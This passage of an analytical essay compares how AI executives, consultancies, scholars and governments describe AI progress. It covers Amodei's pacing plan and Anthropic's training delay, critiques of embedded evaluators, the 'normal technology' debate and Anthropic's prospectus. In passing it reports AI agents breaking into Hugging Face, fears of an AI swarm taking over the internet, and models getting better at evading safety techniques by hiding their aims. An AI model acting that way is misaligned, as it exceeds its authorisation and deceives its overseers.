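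He rejected a slowdown because he thought that if one company stopped, its rivals would build the same thing nearly as fast, and if every company in the democracies slowed down, authoritarian states would keep going. He saw room only for a "slight moderation". He thought export controls on chips could hold autocracies back for a few years, and democracies could use that lead to build AI more carefully.

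By June he was more worried about the pace of government. He wrote that AI can go from "an amusing toy to the full country of geniuses" in the several years that Congress can take to act. If AI ability doubles every four months, it will double nine times, growing about 500-fold, during the three years a law might take. The arrival of the country of geniuses would then seem sudden to legislators, even if engineers had seen it coming for years.

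Amodei wanted tougher rules in his June essay than in his January one, and he pointed to evidence of harm. The shape of progress does not explain the change, because both essays describe the same exponential. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had shown that leading AI systems could threaten banks and infrastructure through cyberattacks, and he concluded that the risks were "clearly here". He proposed regulating AI somewhat as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Independent testers would examine the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the others. The government could block a model that failed. He added that AI might soon resemble weaponizable nuclear material more than aircraft, and would then need stricter rules.

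Abroad, he wanted democracies to form a coalition, share chips with each other and deny them to adversaries. *The limits of a coalition of democracies*, from the Toda Peace Institute, objected that risks on the scale he describes extend beyond the coalition's borders, and that countries excluded from writing the rules are unlikely to cooperate.

Others at Anthropic and elsewhere were already discussing a slowdown. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) described a recent Anthropic Institute essay that ended by calling for one. Felstead warned that antitrust law might forbid companies from agreeing to slow down. In July, according to the think tank IFP, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination.

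### The September argument

Amodei began by writing that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly building the next AI. He had previously described progress as a steady exponential, but in this account the doubling time is shrinking. METR's partly redacted assessment of Anthropic a month later supports this account.

His second reason was the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The damage was minor, but Amodei thought that a more capable swarm with the same faults could cause a catastrophe. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. That timeline depends on his first reason because it assumes that capabilities keep advancing at the new pace.

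He then explained why he had not wanted a pause in 2023, when an open letter called for one. He said it was unclear what anyone would do with the extra time, because models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by "performing experiments on bacteria". Current models can do these things, and he calls them an "almost endless gold mine of insight". He believes that spending one or two extra years on alignment before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

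Like OpenAI's argument for iterative deployment, this reasoning assumes that today's models resemble the dangerous ones closely enough that what people learn from handling them will still apply. But Amodei concludes that developers should also take longer before building the next models. This would give people more time to respond, which addresses a weakness in OpenAI's argument. If ability doubled every eight months instead of every four, it would grow less than threefold instead of eightfold during a safety fix that takes a year. But slower progress doesn't help if the lessons stop applying once AI is more powerful than people, which is when Amodei expected hidden flaws to appear.

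His dismissal of a pause in 2023 is less convincing. Legislators and security teams could have used the time, even though alignment researchers may have had little to study, and in June he had complained that policy was at least a year behind. His best answer, also from June, is that nobody in 2023 knew what form the risks would take, so a law written then might have added paperwork and missed the real dangers. That is an argument against detailed safety rules, but not against better security or more time for public debate, which he now counts among the benefits of slowing down.

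The plan itself has three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every leading AI company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, roughly the access its employees have. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this step alone.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some kinds of agreement need government support because of the legal obstacles.
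3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The rest of the plan depends most on the evaluators, because a company has little reason to slow down if it cannot tell whether its rivals have. Amodei stressed that pacing does not mean halting training and that progress "will still seem fast". Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, reported support from the heads of two competitors on the day the news broke.

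Amodei's January objection still applies to the second step. He estimated in November that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Using that entire lead for safety work would gain them at most a year, and he hopes for one or two years. To gain more time, either China has to slow down too or export controls have to widen the lead. He says that the steps need not come in strict order and that some may be much harder than others, but the third step looks necessary to gain the time he wants.

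### What a six-week delay buys

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of data. He said the company wanted to improve alignment and the security of its model weights, and that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models to alignment and related work. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before it uses a new model for research on making AI more capable.

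Amodei also outlined a law that would require such measures. Companies would have to assess risks, undergo outside testing and auditing, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement and provide for pacing more generally. He suggested that this limit initially be a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly better model to improve its successors. He still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

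The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled how much time these measures would gain. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives a median estimate that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, about 5 to 7% of its length. Research continues during the delay, so the training run can start with better methods. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

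*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" compared with the few months that usually separate American companies. A delay can be substantial by that standard, using up a large part of a company's lead, and still hardly change when the technology arrives. That is a good argument for the coordination Amodei wants, and a reason not to count the pause as six weeks of extra safety. The delay may still be worthwhile if Anthropic's weights are harder to steal in January than they were in November, a benefit that an estimate in days leaves out.

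Waiting periods work better in the same model because they recur with every new system and interrupt the loop in which AI improves AI. A 14-day wait for each system throughout takeoff would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are medians of wide distributions, and the estimates for the longer wait are based on the generous assumption that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Lifland welcomes the measures but thinks making the risk very small would take many years. The group would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate with China, resuming only if the talks fail.

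### Who should set the pace

Dave Karpf, who often critiques technology executives' manifestos, accepts in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei is sincere, and agrees with him that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he objects that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself, on terms that all suit Anthropic and that the company can revise when they become inconvenient. As evidence of the company's priorities, he notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay its stock market listing.

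Karpf's best example is the embedded evaluators, whom Amodei had compared to the supervisors who work inside banks. Those supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators whom a company invites have no such power behind them. Pay is also a problem. If Anthropic's backers pay evaluators as much as its engineers earn, the evaluators depend on people with a stake in the company. If they earn a fifth as much, the good ones will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. Karpf expects the relationship to resemble the one between Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

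The best reply is that Amodei does not want to leave the matter to companies. In June he asked for a government power to block dangerous models, and in November for a legal duty to admit evaluators and for testing by public agencies or organisations they license. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes two further provisions. States could pass stricter laws than the federal one, and a company that complied would remain liable for harm caused by its carelessness. Both are hard to explain as self-interest, because an industry seeking a law that favoured it would normally try to prevent them.

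This answers the charge that Amodei wants only self-regulation, but until such a law passes, Karpf is right about the current arrangements. Anthropic chose to admit its evaluators and could presumably ask them to leave. Giving evaluators legal status would not resolve the question of pay unless the law also said who funds them and how soon they may join a company they have inspected.

### Danger and manageable risk

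Amodei warned in September of "catastrophic damage", and six days later Anthropic announced that it was bringing in outside evaluators to test its models and safeguards. In *On Danger, Risk, and the Space Between* (2026), M. Alejandra Parra-Orlandoni notes the change of vocabulary and finds the same pattern across AI policy, where "danger is invoked and risk is administered."

The essay distinguishes danger from risk, drawing on the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the sociologist Robert Castel. People who talk about danger focus on what must never happen and who is to blame, which can justify emergency powers. People who talk about risk focus on probabilities and who manages them, which leads to audits and reports. An audit will not satisfy someone who thinks a company is gambling with human survival, and a warning of catastrophe sounds like prophecy to someone who works with probabilities.

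Parra-Orlandoni describes three ways this goes wrong. Facebook published safety reports and dashboards, but after leaked research showed that it knew of harm to teenagers, publishing more of them could not rebut the accusation that it had known and done nothing. During the pandemic, governors quickly received emergency powers but then needed months to work out rules for using them. Before 2008, each bank measured the risks on its own balance sheet, but nobody was responsible for the risk that they would all fail together.

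The last case bears most directly on Anthropic. Evaluators inside one company can examine its models, but no company is responsible for managing the danger created by the race between companies. Amodei's second step is an attempt to assign that responsibility.

He has a good reply to the broader criticism. In November he argued that the chance of disaster depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong, so building AI is not like rolling dice with fixed odds. If so, people reduce a danger by turning it into a list of things to check. In aviation, everyone understands that a crash is a catastrophe, and regulators prevent crashes with inspections and the power to ground aircraft.

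The comparison is limited because aviation regulators learned much of what they know by investigating crashes, and nobody could investigate a disaster that ended human control. Mowshowitz also complains that Amodei asserts without argument that careful work can make the risks very small. Amodei does set one absolute limit, which belongs to the language of danger. He writes that if Anthropic ever came to believe that it could not build AI safely, "we would stop." He does not say there what finding would convince the company.

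## How consultancies and governments describe AI

Consultancies describe how ordinary businesses use AI models. This use changes much more slowly than the models' capabilities, which are what AI companies mostly describe. A survey of businesses cannot show whether AI itself is improving smoothly or in jumps, but executives use such surveys to judge how soon AI will affect them.

### Big plans and flat profits

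*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, carried out for the consultancy McKinsey in May and June. Nearly nine in ten said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one part of the business. The share who said their organisation was scaling AI across all its operations rose to 44%, from 38% a year earlier. Eight in ten said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% said it had contributed at all to their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as in 2025.

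The subtitle, *On the road to ROI*, implies that the return on investment is coming. McKinsey bases that hope largely on the 6% of respondents it calls high performers, who attribute at least 5% of operating profit to AI and describe its value as significant. Nearly three-quarters of them said their organisations had fundamentally redesigned how they work because of AI, compared with a quarter of other respondents. McKinsey concludes that the likely winners are companies that "transform their businesses, not just adopt AI tools".

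The evidence for this advice is weak. The high performers are 92 people who judged their own companies' results, and a company that already profits from AI has more reason to reorganise around it. McKinsey also uses "transform" more narrowly than Altman's and Amodei's essays do, to mean reorganising a company rather than changing society.

Business leaders have expected AI to shrink far more workforces than it has. In 2025, 32% of survey respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but a year later 14% reported that it had. Now 39% expect cuts in the coming year, and if they overestimate by the same proportion, about 17% will see them. This estimate is crude, because one wrong forecast is weak evidence about the next. The survey also closed on 8 June, so it missed most of the acceleration that Amodei dated to the summer.

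Tinkoff and Van der Veken lead QuantumBlack, McKinsey's AI business, which sells help with the kind of redesign the survey recommends. McKinsey benefits if clients believe that AI is powerful but hard to profit from without reorganising. If AI raised profits by itself, clients would need less advice, and if it never raised them, clients would stop asking for it. This is a reason to trust McKinsey's recommendations less than its measurements. The incentive doesn't make the figures wrong, and a firm that only wanted to excite its clients could have left out the flat profits.

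McKinsey also asked which of fifteen risks respondents' organisations were working to reduce. The list includes inaccuracy, cyberattacks, privacy, copyright, job losses, environmental impact and national security, but not people losing control of AI or AI research that speeds itself up. The nearest item is "unauthorized or unintended action", which could cover anything from an agent that deletes a customer database to the break-in at Hugging Face.

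This focus is understandable, because McKinsey was asking what a company does about its own use of AI, and an insurer can't do much about the race between AI developers. Still, an executive who learns about AI mainly from such surveys will hear only about what Parra-Orlandoni calls "risk", never "danger", and will think of AI's dangers as operational problems.

### Accenture as an evaluator

Press reports in September described another consultancy, Accenture, as Anthropic's first embedded evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) confirms the partnership and calls it "an important step" towards meeting the commitment in Amodei's essay. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes testing models and safeguards and assessing the models' alignment. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build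 capacity for such evaluations.

*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, though Anthropic acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture has another conflict of interest besides the fee. It helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so a finding that leading models are too dangerous to use could hurt its main business. Anthropic counts that experience as an advantage because Accenture knows how companies use AI in practice. The experience should help most with the operational problems on McKinsey's list, and is less obviously relevant to whether a model would deceive the people overseeing it.

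### The case for normal technology

The slow returns that McKinsey found are consistent with *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published it in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They expect AI to be transformative, but gradually, over decades.

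Their argument depends on separating several stages that people often treat as one. Invention produces new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. People and companies then adopt the products, and diffusion is the wider process in which use spreads and organisations, laws and habits adjust. Different factors limit the speed of each stage, and most of the economic effect comes at the end.

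OpenAI argues that change will be gradual because the models themselves improve smoothly, so a sudden leap in ability would undermine its case. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, accept that AI methods may improve suddenly but argue that the economy would still change slowly, because people would have to build products with the new methods, test them and reorganise work around them.

They give several reasons for expecting this to take decades:

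- **Mistakes are costly.** The medical software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it had partly learned to predict what doctors already knew. Failures like this give hospitals good reason to be slow.
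- **Organisations have to change.** For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, electricity did little for productivity. Factories gained only when their owners redesigned them around production lines, which also meant hiring, training and managing people differently.
- **The real world limits how fast AI can learn.** The program AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but it took over two decades, because developers could not let the cars learn by crashing.
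- **Wide use can be shallow.** In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

The electricity example supports McKinsey's advice about redesigning work, and it comes from scholars who don't sell consulting services. It also suggests that the benefits will take longer to arrive than most of McKinsey's clients probably expect.

Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against judging progress by test scores. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but the exam tests recall and application of legal knowledge, which language models do well. Preparing a good court filing requires judgement and has no single right answer. The tasks that would change a profession most are often the hardest to test, so a smooth rise in test scores may be of little help in predicting when the profession will change.

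Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, applied the framework to software engineering, where AI has spread unusually fast. He estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of the job. The rest is deciding what to build, and understanding the result well enough to take responsibility for it. Suppose AI makes the coding ten times faster and leaves everything else alone. The whole job then takes

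*2/3 + (1/3 × 1/10) = 0.7*

of the time it took before, so an engineer gets about 1.4 times as much done. Even instant coding would raise that only to 1.5 times. The calculation fails once AI can also decide what to build and check that it works, so it describes a stage of AI progress, and that stage could be short.

Low reliability also slows adoption. Narayanan's team tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Most tests give the same score to an agent that always succeeds at the same 70% of tasks and one that fails unpredictably at any task 30% of the time. A company can give the first agent the tasks it always completes, but somebody has to check everything the second one does.

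### From slow diffusion to resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to concentrate on resilience, society's capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. They reject nonproliferation, their term for using licences, chip export controls or bans on models with public weights to limit who can obtain powerful AI.

They object to nonproliferation mainly because it is fragile. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and training keeps getting cheaper, so governments would need increasingly harsh enforcement. If only a few companies had powerful AI, a single stolen model or failed safeguard could also endanger everybody. They would rather strengthen defences in the places attackers target. For example, email providers can stop AI-written phishing emails by improving their filters, which also catch the ones people write. Governments can make biological attacks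 harder by improving the screening of synthetic biology orders.

Experts disagree deeply about whether AI could become an uncontrollable superintelligence, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect evidence to settle the question soon. They therefore favour measures that help whether or not it could, such as early-warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. Some of their other proposals are riskier. Releasing models publicly spreads defensive tools widely if AI is a normal technology, but nobody can recall a released model that proves uncontrollable. They would pursue such proposals cautiously and be ready to change course.

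Less of this follows from slow diffusion than many readers assumed. Discussing whether AI is normal in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) accepted Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about jobs but thought the risks justified extraordinary government action. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan replied that their arguments about jobs and about risks are separate. Slow diffusion explains why AI will change employment gradually, but it doesn't protect against misuse, because an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption".

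Their case on misuse depends instead on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. They point out that automated tools have been better than people at finding software flaws for years. Although anyone could download these tools, they came to be used mainly for defense, partly because defenders have better access to the systems they are testing.

But slow diffusion makes resilience harder to achieve. A hospital that takes years to adopt AI for treating patients will probably take years to adopt it for protecting its network, for the same reasons, while a criminal can use a new model on the day it appears. Kapoor and Narayanan partly concede this. They expect a rough transition, say schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk, and accept that restricting access for a while could give defenders time to prepare. They also admit that the American government has done little to build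 resilience so far.

Their best reply is that restrictions gain only a few months before similar models become widely available, so hospitals have to improve their defences in any case. That is persuasive for attacks that people already know how to stop, but much less so for an AI system that its own developer can't control.

Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay argued that an AI system that took its instructions too literally would fail early and be withdrawn, because organisations will not trust AI with important decisions until it has proved itself on less important ones. The Hugging Face break-in was far less serious than the catastrophe they consider speculative, but OpenAI's models carried it out before any customer had adopted them. This counts against the view that AI's risks arise mainly from deployment rather than development.

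### The objection from inside the labs

The most important criticism of Narayanan and Kapoor comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which argues that they look at the most cautious users, while the boldest ones set the pace. Hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but in one study the paper cites, 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions. General-purpose AI is so easy to use that people can start using it at work without committee approval, a contract or a training course, and without telling anyone.

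This is good evidence that AI use can spread quickly, but weaker evidence that its effects will. The same gap appears in the McKinsey survey, where most people say AI makes them more productive but most organisations report no gain in profit.

The forecasters' other argument is much stronger. The adopters they care about most are the AI companies, which face few regulations, employ the world's most skilled users and can put a new model to work as soon as it is ready. If AI speeds up research inside these companies, its abilities could far exceed human level before the average factory has changed its layout. The forecasters expect this feedback loop to begin within two to ten years.

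Narayanan and Kapoor predict that the automation of AI research will increase gradually, with no sudden jump. The AI Futures Project agrees but thinks the increase will be very steep, and compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski. Their main disagreement is therefore about speed, though people often describe it as a dispute between gradual and sudden change.

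METR's October assessment of Anthropic supports the forecasters' claims about the speed of AI progress. The flat profits in McKinsey's survey are not evidence against those claims, because a survey of insurers, retailers and manufacturers doesn't measure what happens inside an AI laboratory.

Narayanan thinks the AI that came out of such a laboratory would still face the old limits. He notes that medical treatments often need trials that involve thousands of patients and last 10 to 15 years, and no amount of computing removes that step. The forecasters answer that better AI could learn from far less data, as a teenager learns to drive in a few months, and could help people get through bureaucracy faster.

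Narayanan is right about at least some medical trials. Finding out whether patients are alive after five years takes five years, however clever the researcher is. But the limits he describes mostly slow down benefits. Breaking into a bank's computers requires no clinical trial or redesigned factory, so serious harm from AI could arrive much sooner than its largest benefits.

### What the authors have revised

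Five months after the original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) tried to correct some misunderstandings of it in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They wrote that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable, and that "AI as Technology" might have been a better title in an ideal world. They noted that AI companions and "AI psychosis" had surprised most observers, whereas the election manipulation many people predicted had not happened. They also said they should have made clearer that resilience is meant for widespread everyday harms as well as catastrophes.

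At that point they said their central claim would hold even if AI began to improve itself. Narayanan was more cautious in July 2026. He told a machine learning conference that the framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave recursive self-improvement as a possible cause. He said he was not very worried about it, because no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

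Narayanan now treats recursive self-improvement as a possible exception to his framework. This is a significant concession, because the AI Futures Project's whole case is that recursive self-improvement is coming. His remaining argument about jobs may well be right, but it does not cover loss of control or cyberattacks.

### How governments describe AI

Governments rarely say whether they expect AI to progress smoothly or in jumps. Their plans are mostly about who should use AI, how soon, and who should be in charge, so readers have to infer the expected pattern of progress from the measures they propose.

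The Trump administration's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) describes a race for global dominance and predicts an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance "all at once". But its view of adoption is close to that of McKinsey and of Narayanan and Kapoor, as it identifies slow uptake, especially in large, established organisations, as a bottleneck. Its measures to remove obstacles include lighter regulation, faster permits for data centres, places where companies can try out AI under relaxed rules, and exports of American AI to allies. The plan also addresses risk, calling for chip export controls and for federal testing of leading models for national security risks.

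President Trump described AI in much starker terms at the United Nations in September 2026, less than two weeks after Amodei called for a slowdown. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) quotes him as saying that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins." If that is true, a country has little room to slow down, because it could lose everything. The remark also implies a discontinuity, because it describes a race with a finish line in which the runner-up gets nothing.

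Narayanan rejects this idea. He argues that no particular capability will give one country the economic rewards of AI, because those rewards depend on years of adoption afterwards. He has the better evidence on the economy, since electricity and computers also brought economic gains slowly. But a short lead in cyberattacks might be decisive even if factories took decades to change, so Trump's claim is most plausible for military power, where slow diffusion matters least.

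Sinha argues that terms such as "super intelligence" distort how people understand computer systems and misdirect their concern, whether the speaker is promising utopia or warning of rogue machines. Trump wanted the new term to replace "artificial intelligence". That would give ordinary chatbots a dramatic label and make it harder for listeners to tell today's systems from the ones that worry Pachocki and Amodei.

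In its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, China's State Council set targets for smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, on the way to an "intelligent society" by 2035. The plan covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. It describes progress as gradual, with each stage preparing for the next, but the stages are short. The whole transformation is scheduled to take about ten years, while Narayanan and Kapoor would expect one like it to take several decades.

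Adoption targets can mislead, judging by McKinsey's figures. Nearly nine in ten respondents report regular use of AI in at least one part of their organisation, but most of them see no effect on profit. China could likewise reach its 90% adoption target on schedule and still have most of the reorganising left to do.

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, came closest to presenting sudden AI progress as a safety risk. On 30 November 2026, the day Amodei announced Anthropic's delay, Burnham warned that AI could be near a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. He called on countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

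The timetable is hard to reconcile with the warning. If the tipping point is near, an agreement that countries begin to negotiate in 2027 may come too late, and principles alone would not stop a company that reached the tipping point first. Burnham might reply that a national law could not stop such a company either, because the leading developers are in other countries. That is a fair argument for starting with an international agreement, but the agreement could still come too late.

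The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, says that AI progress through 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its current rate, or accelerate sharply if AI begins to speed up AI research. It also describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait for proof. The report recommends no specific policy but discusses layers of safeguards and ways to make society more resilient.

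That uncertainty is easier to defend than Trump's finish line or China's timetable, but it is harder to turn into policy because a government has to decide how much to spend on each possibility. A government could start with measures that help in every case, as Narayanan and Kapoor prefer. That approach doesn't settle whether to slow AI development, which may be essential if progress is about to accelerate but has serious drawbacks if progress is about to stall.

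People who warn of a sudden jump disagree about how to respond. Trump and Burnham both describe a threshold, but Trump wants to cross it first, while Burnham wants countries to agree on human control before anyone does. Gradualists also disagree. OpenAI used smooth progress to justify releasing models, while Narayanan and Kapoor use slow diffusion to argue for stronger defences in the rest of society. Their recommendations depend at least as much on whether they fear a rival country, a criminal or the AI itself as on how gradual or sudden they expect progress to be.

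| Speaker | Main audience | Framing | Recommended measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2025 | The public and policymakers | Continuous progress with enormous effects | Release models and learn from their use |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Governments and rival developers | A steepening curve, with grave danger within 6 to 12 months | Slow down together, with outside evaluators |
| Tinkoff and colleagues, August 2026 | Business executives | Gradual uptake, with larger gains for companies that reorganise | Redesign work around AI |
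| Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025 | Policymakers and researchers | Transformative effects spread over decades, even if AI methods jump | Resilience |
| *America's AI Action Plan*, July 2025 | Federal agencies and industry | A race towards several revolutions at once, held back by slow adoption | Remove obstacles to building and using AI |
| Trump, September 2026 | World leaders | A race with a single winner | Win it |
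| China's State Council, August 2025 | Ministries and local governments | Staged adoption that transforms society by 2035 | Spread AI through every major sector |
| Burnham, November 2026 | Other governments | A tipping point that may be near | An international agreement on human control |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Policymakers | Several plausible paths, from a slowdown to sharp acceleration | No specific policy |

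## Whether public statements match what developers expect

People who distrust AI companies often suspect that what executives say publicly differs from what they expect. Some think executives exaggerate how soon and how dangerously AI will advance, because a powerful technology impresses investors. Others think executives understate both, because the truth would alarm customers and regulators. Proving either claim requires a public and a private statement by the same people, on the same question, from about the same time.

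Suppose an executive tells a conference in May that AGI is ten years away, and in the same week writes to a colleague that it is two years away. The executive's public statement doesn't match their private expectation. If the colleague had written the message, it might only mean that two people disagree. If the executive had written it in November, it might reflect a change of mind, as when Amodei changed his mind about slowing down between January and September 2026. And if the message called AI dangerous without giving a date, it would be about risk rather than timing, since somebody can expect slow progress and still expect it to end badly.

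Very little of the evidence passes this test. Most of it consists of documents written for investors, data that a company chose to publish, and accounts from employees. It is also more informative about how dangerous developers expect AI to be and how fast they expect it to advance than about whether they expect gradual or sudden progress.

### Anthropic's prospectus

Before selling shares to the American public, a company must file a prospectus on Form S-1 describing its business and risks. Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, reported that risk factors fill 93 of its 335 pages, or 28%. In the prospectus of SpaceX, a rocket company that also competes with Anthropic in AI, risk factors took up 38 of more than 250 pages, or at most about 15%.

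ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the filing's best-known sentence, which begins "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers". The concerns are that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if people build and run it without appropriate safeguards.

Amodei had been much more direct in September, when he warned in his own name that AI agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He has also put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). American law requires him, as chief executive, to sign a filing like this one, but an investor who read only that "concerns have been raised" would not guess that he held such a view.

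The two documents differ in a similar way on recursive self-improvement. In the essay, Amodei wrote that AI was already accelerating its own development. In the prospectus, Anthropic wrote that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research", but it presented the consequences as possibilities. Progress could go "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", which could hurt the business. It also wrote that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their aims, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

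A week later, Anthropic made the warning much more specific. Hunt (2026) reported in *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A* that Anthropic had written in an amended filing of 2 November that future models might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. Anthropic based this on internal estimates for its next models and wrote that no current model had crossed that threshold. METR's October estimate of Anthropic's pace was already near the threshold, so it seems hard to tell whether a model has crossed it.

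Anthropic also wrote in the amendment that it had once failed to notice in time that its research had sped up substantially, and that this could happen again, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026). A company's public statements can therefore be wrong because its private expectations were wrong. Critics usually assume instead that people inside an AI company know how fast things are moving and decide how much to reveal.

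### Alarming or reassuring?

Reporters treated Anthropic's prospectus as extreme. Nolan called its risk factors "perhaps the wildest set of risk disclosures ever seen" from a company preparing to go public. But in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz complains that existential risk appears only briefly and in the passive voice, that Anthropic mostly treats alignment as an ordinary engineering problem, and that the company is "downplaying the danger quite a lot."

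Nolan compared the prospectus with what other companies tell investors, while Mowshowitz compared it with what Anthropic says elsewhere. The prospectus is extraordinary by Nolan's standard, but Mowshowitz's comparison is closer to the one we need because the speaker and subject stay roughly the same and only the audience changes. He is right, at least about extinction.

The page count is weak evidence for either reading. The 93 pages also cover losing key staff, local opposition to data centres, a shortage of computing power and dependence on a few large customers. A company that thought extinction unlikely could write just as many pages about its risks.

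Part of the explanation is legal. Investors can sue a company that leaves an important risk out of its prospectus but have little to complain about if it lists too many, so lawyers include almost every risk, usually without saying how likely it is. In September, before the filing was public, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* anticipated this with a mock risk factor saying there was "no guarantee" that the company's products would not bring about the collapse of civilisation. The wording in the actual filing was milder.

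The company also has reasons to reassure investors and customers, since it wants a high share price and its customers want to know that the product is safe. The State of AI, a news site, argued that no bank selling shares in a company this size wants headlines in which the company's own alignment lead admits there is no plan. It said that companies "spend money suppressing" such messages rather than designing them.

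Recursive self-improvement is an unusual risk because Anthropic also has a reason to advertise it. Mowshowitz writes that the company's central business plan is to "close the loop" by having AI build better AI, and that it tells investors it will otherwise lose to its rivals. So when Anthropic writes that it may soon reach its threshold, investors will differ on whether that is a danger or a reason to buy. IT之家 notes the sceptics' point that a prospectus is partly promotional, but says governments should still take the warning seriously and prepare rules.

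The prospectus describes AI's benefits without caution. In it, Anthropic wrote that it expects AI to "rapidly transform every sector of the global economy", with more impact than industrialisation, electricity, semiconductors and the internet had. The prospectus is therefore close to the essays on how transformative AI will be, but softer on how badly it could go.

Mowshowitz also thought Anthropic was understating its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He noted that the prospectus committed it to embedded evaluators but left the rest of the pacing plan to the whole industry. Five weeks later, Anthropic delayed its next training run without waiting for anyone else. The delay was short, but investors who relied on the prospectus would not have expected it. This is some evidence that the company presented itself to them as more ordinary than it is.

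The two documents, both public, show that Anthropic adjusts its tone to the audience. A dishonest company would do this, but so would an honest one following legal advice, so the difference doesn't prove that anyone at Anthropic privately believes something the company denies.

### OpenAI's internal measurements

OpenAI has published data on how much its own researchers rely on AI. These figures are useful because they come from inside the company and describe what was happening there while executives were giving speeches about it.

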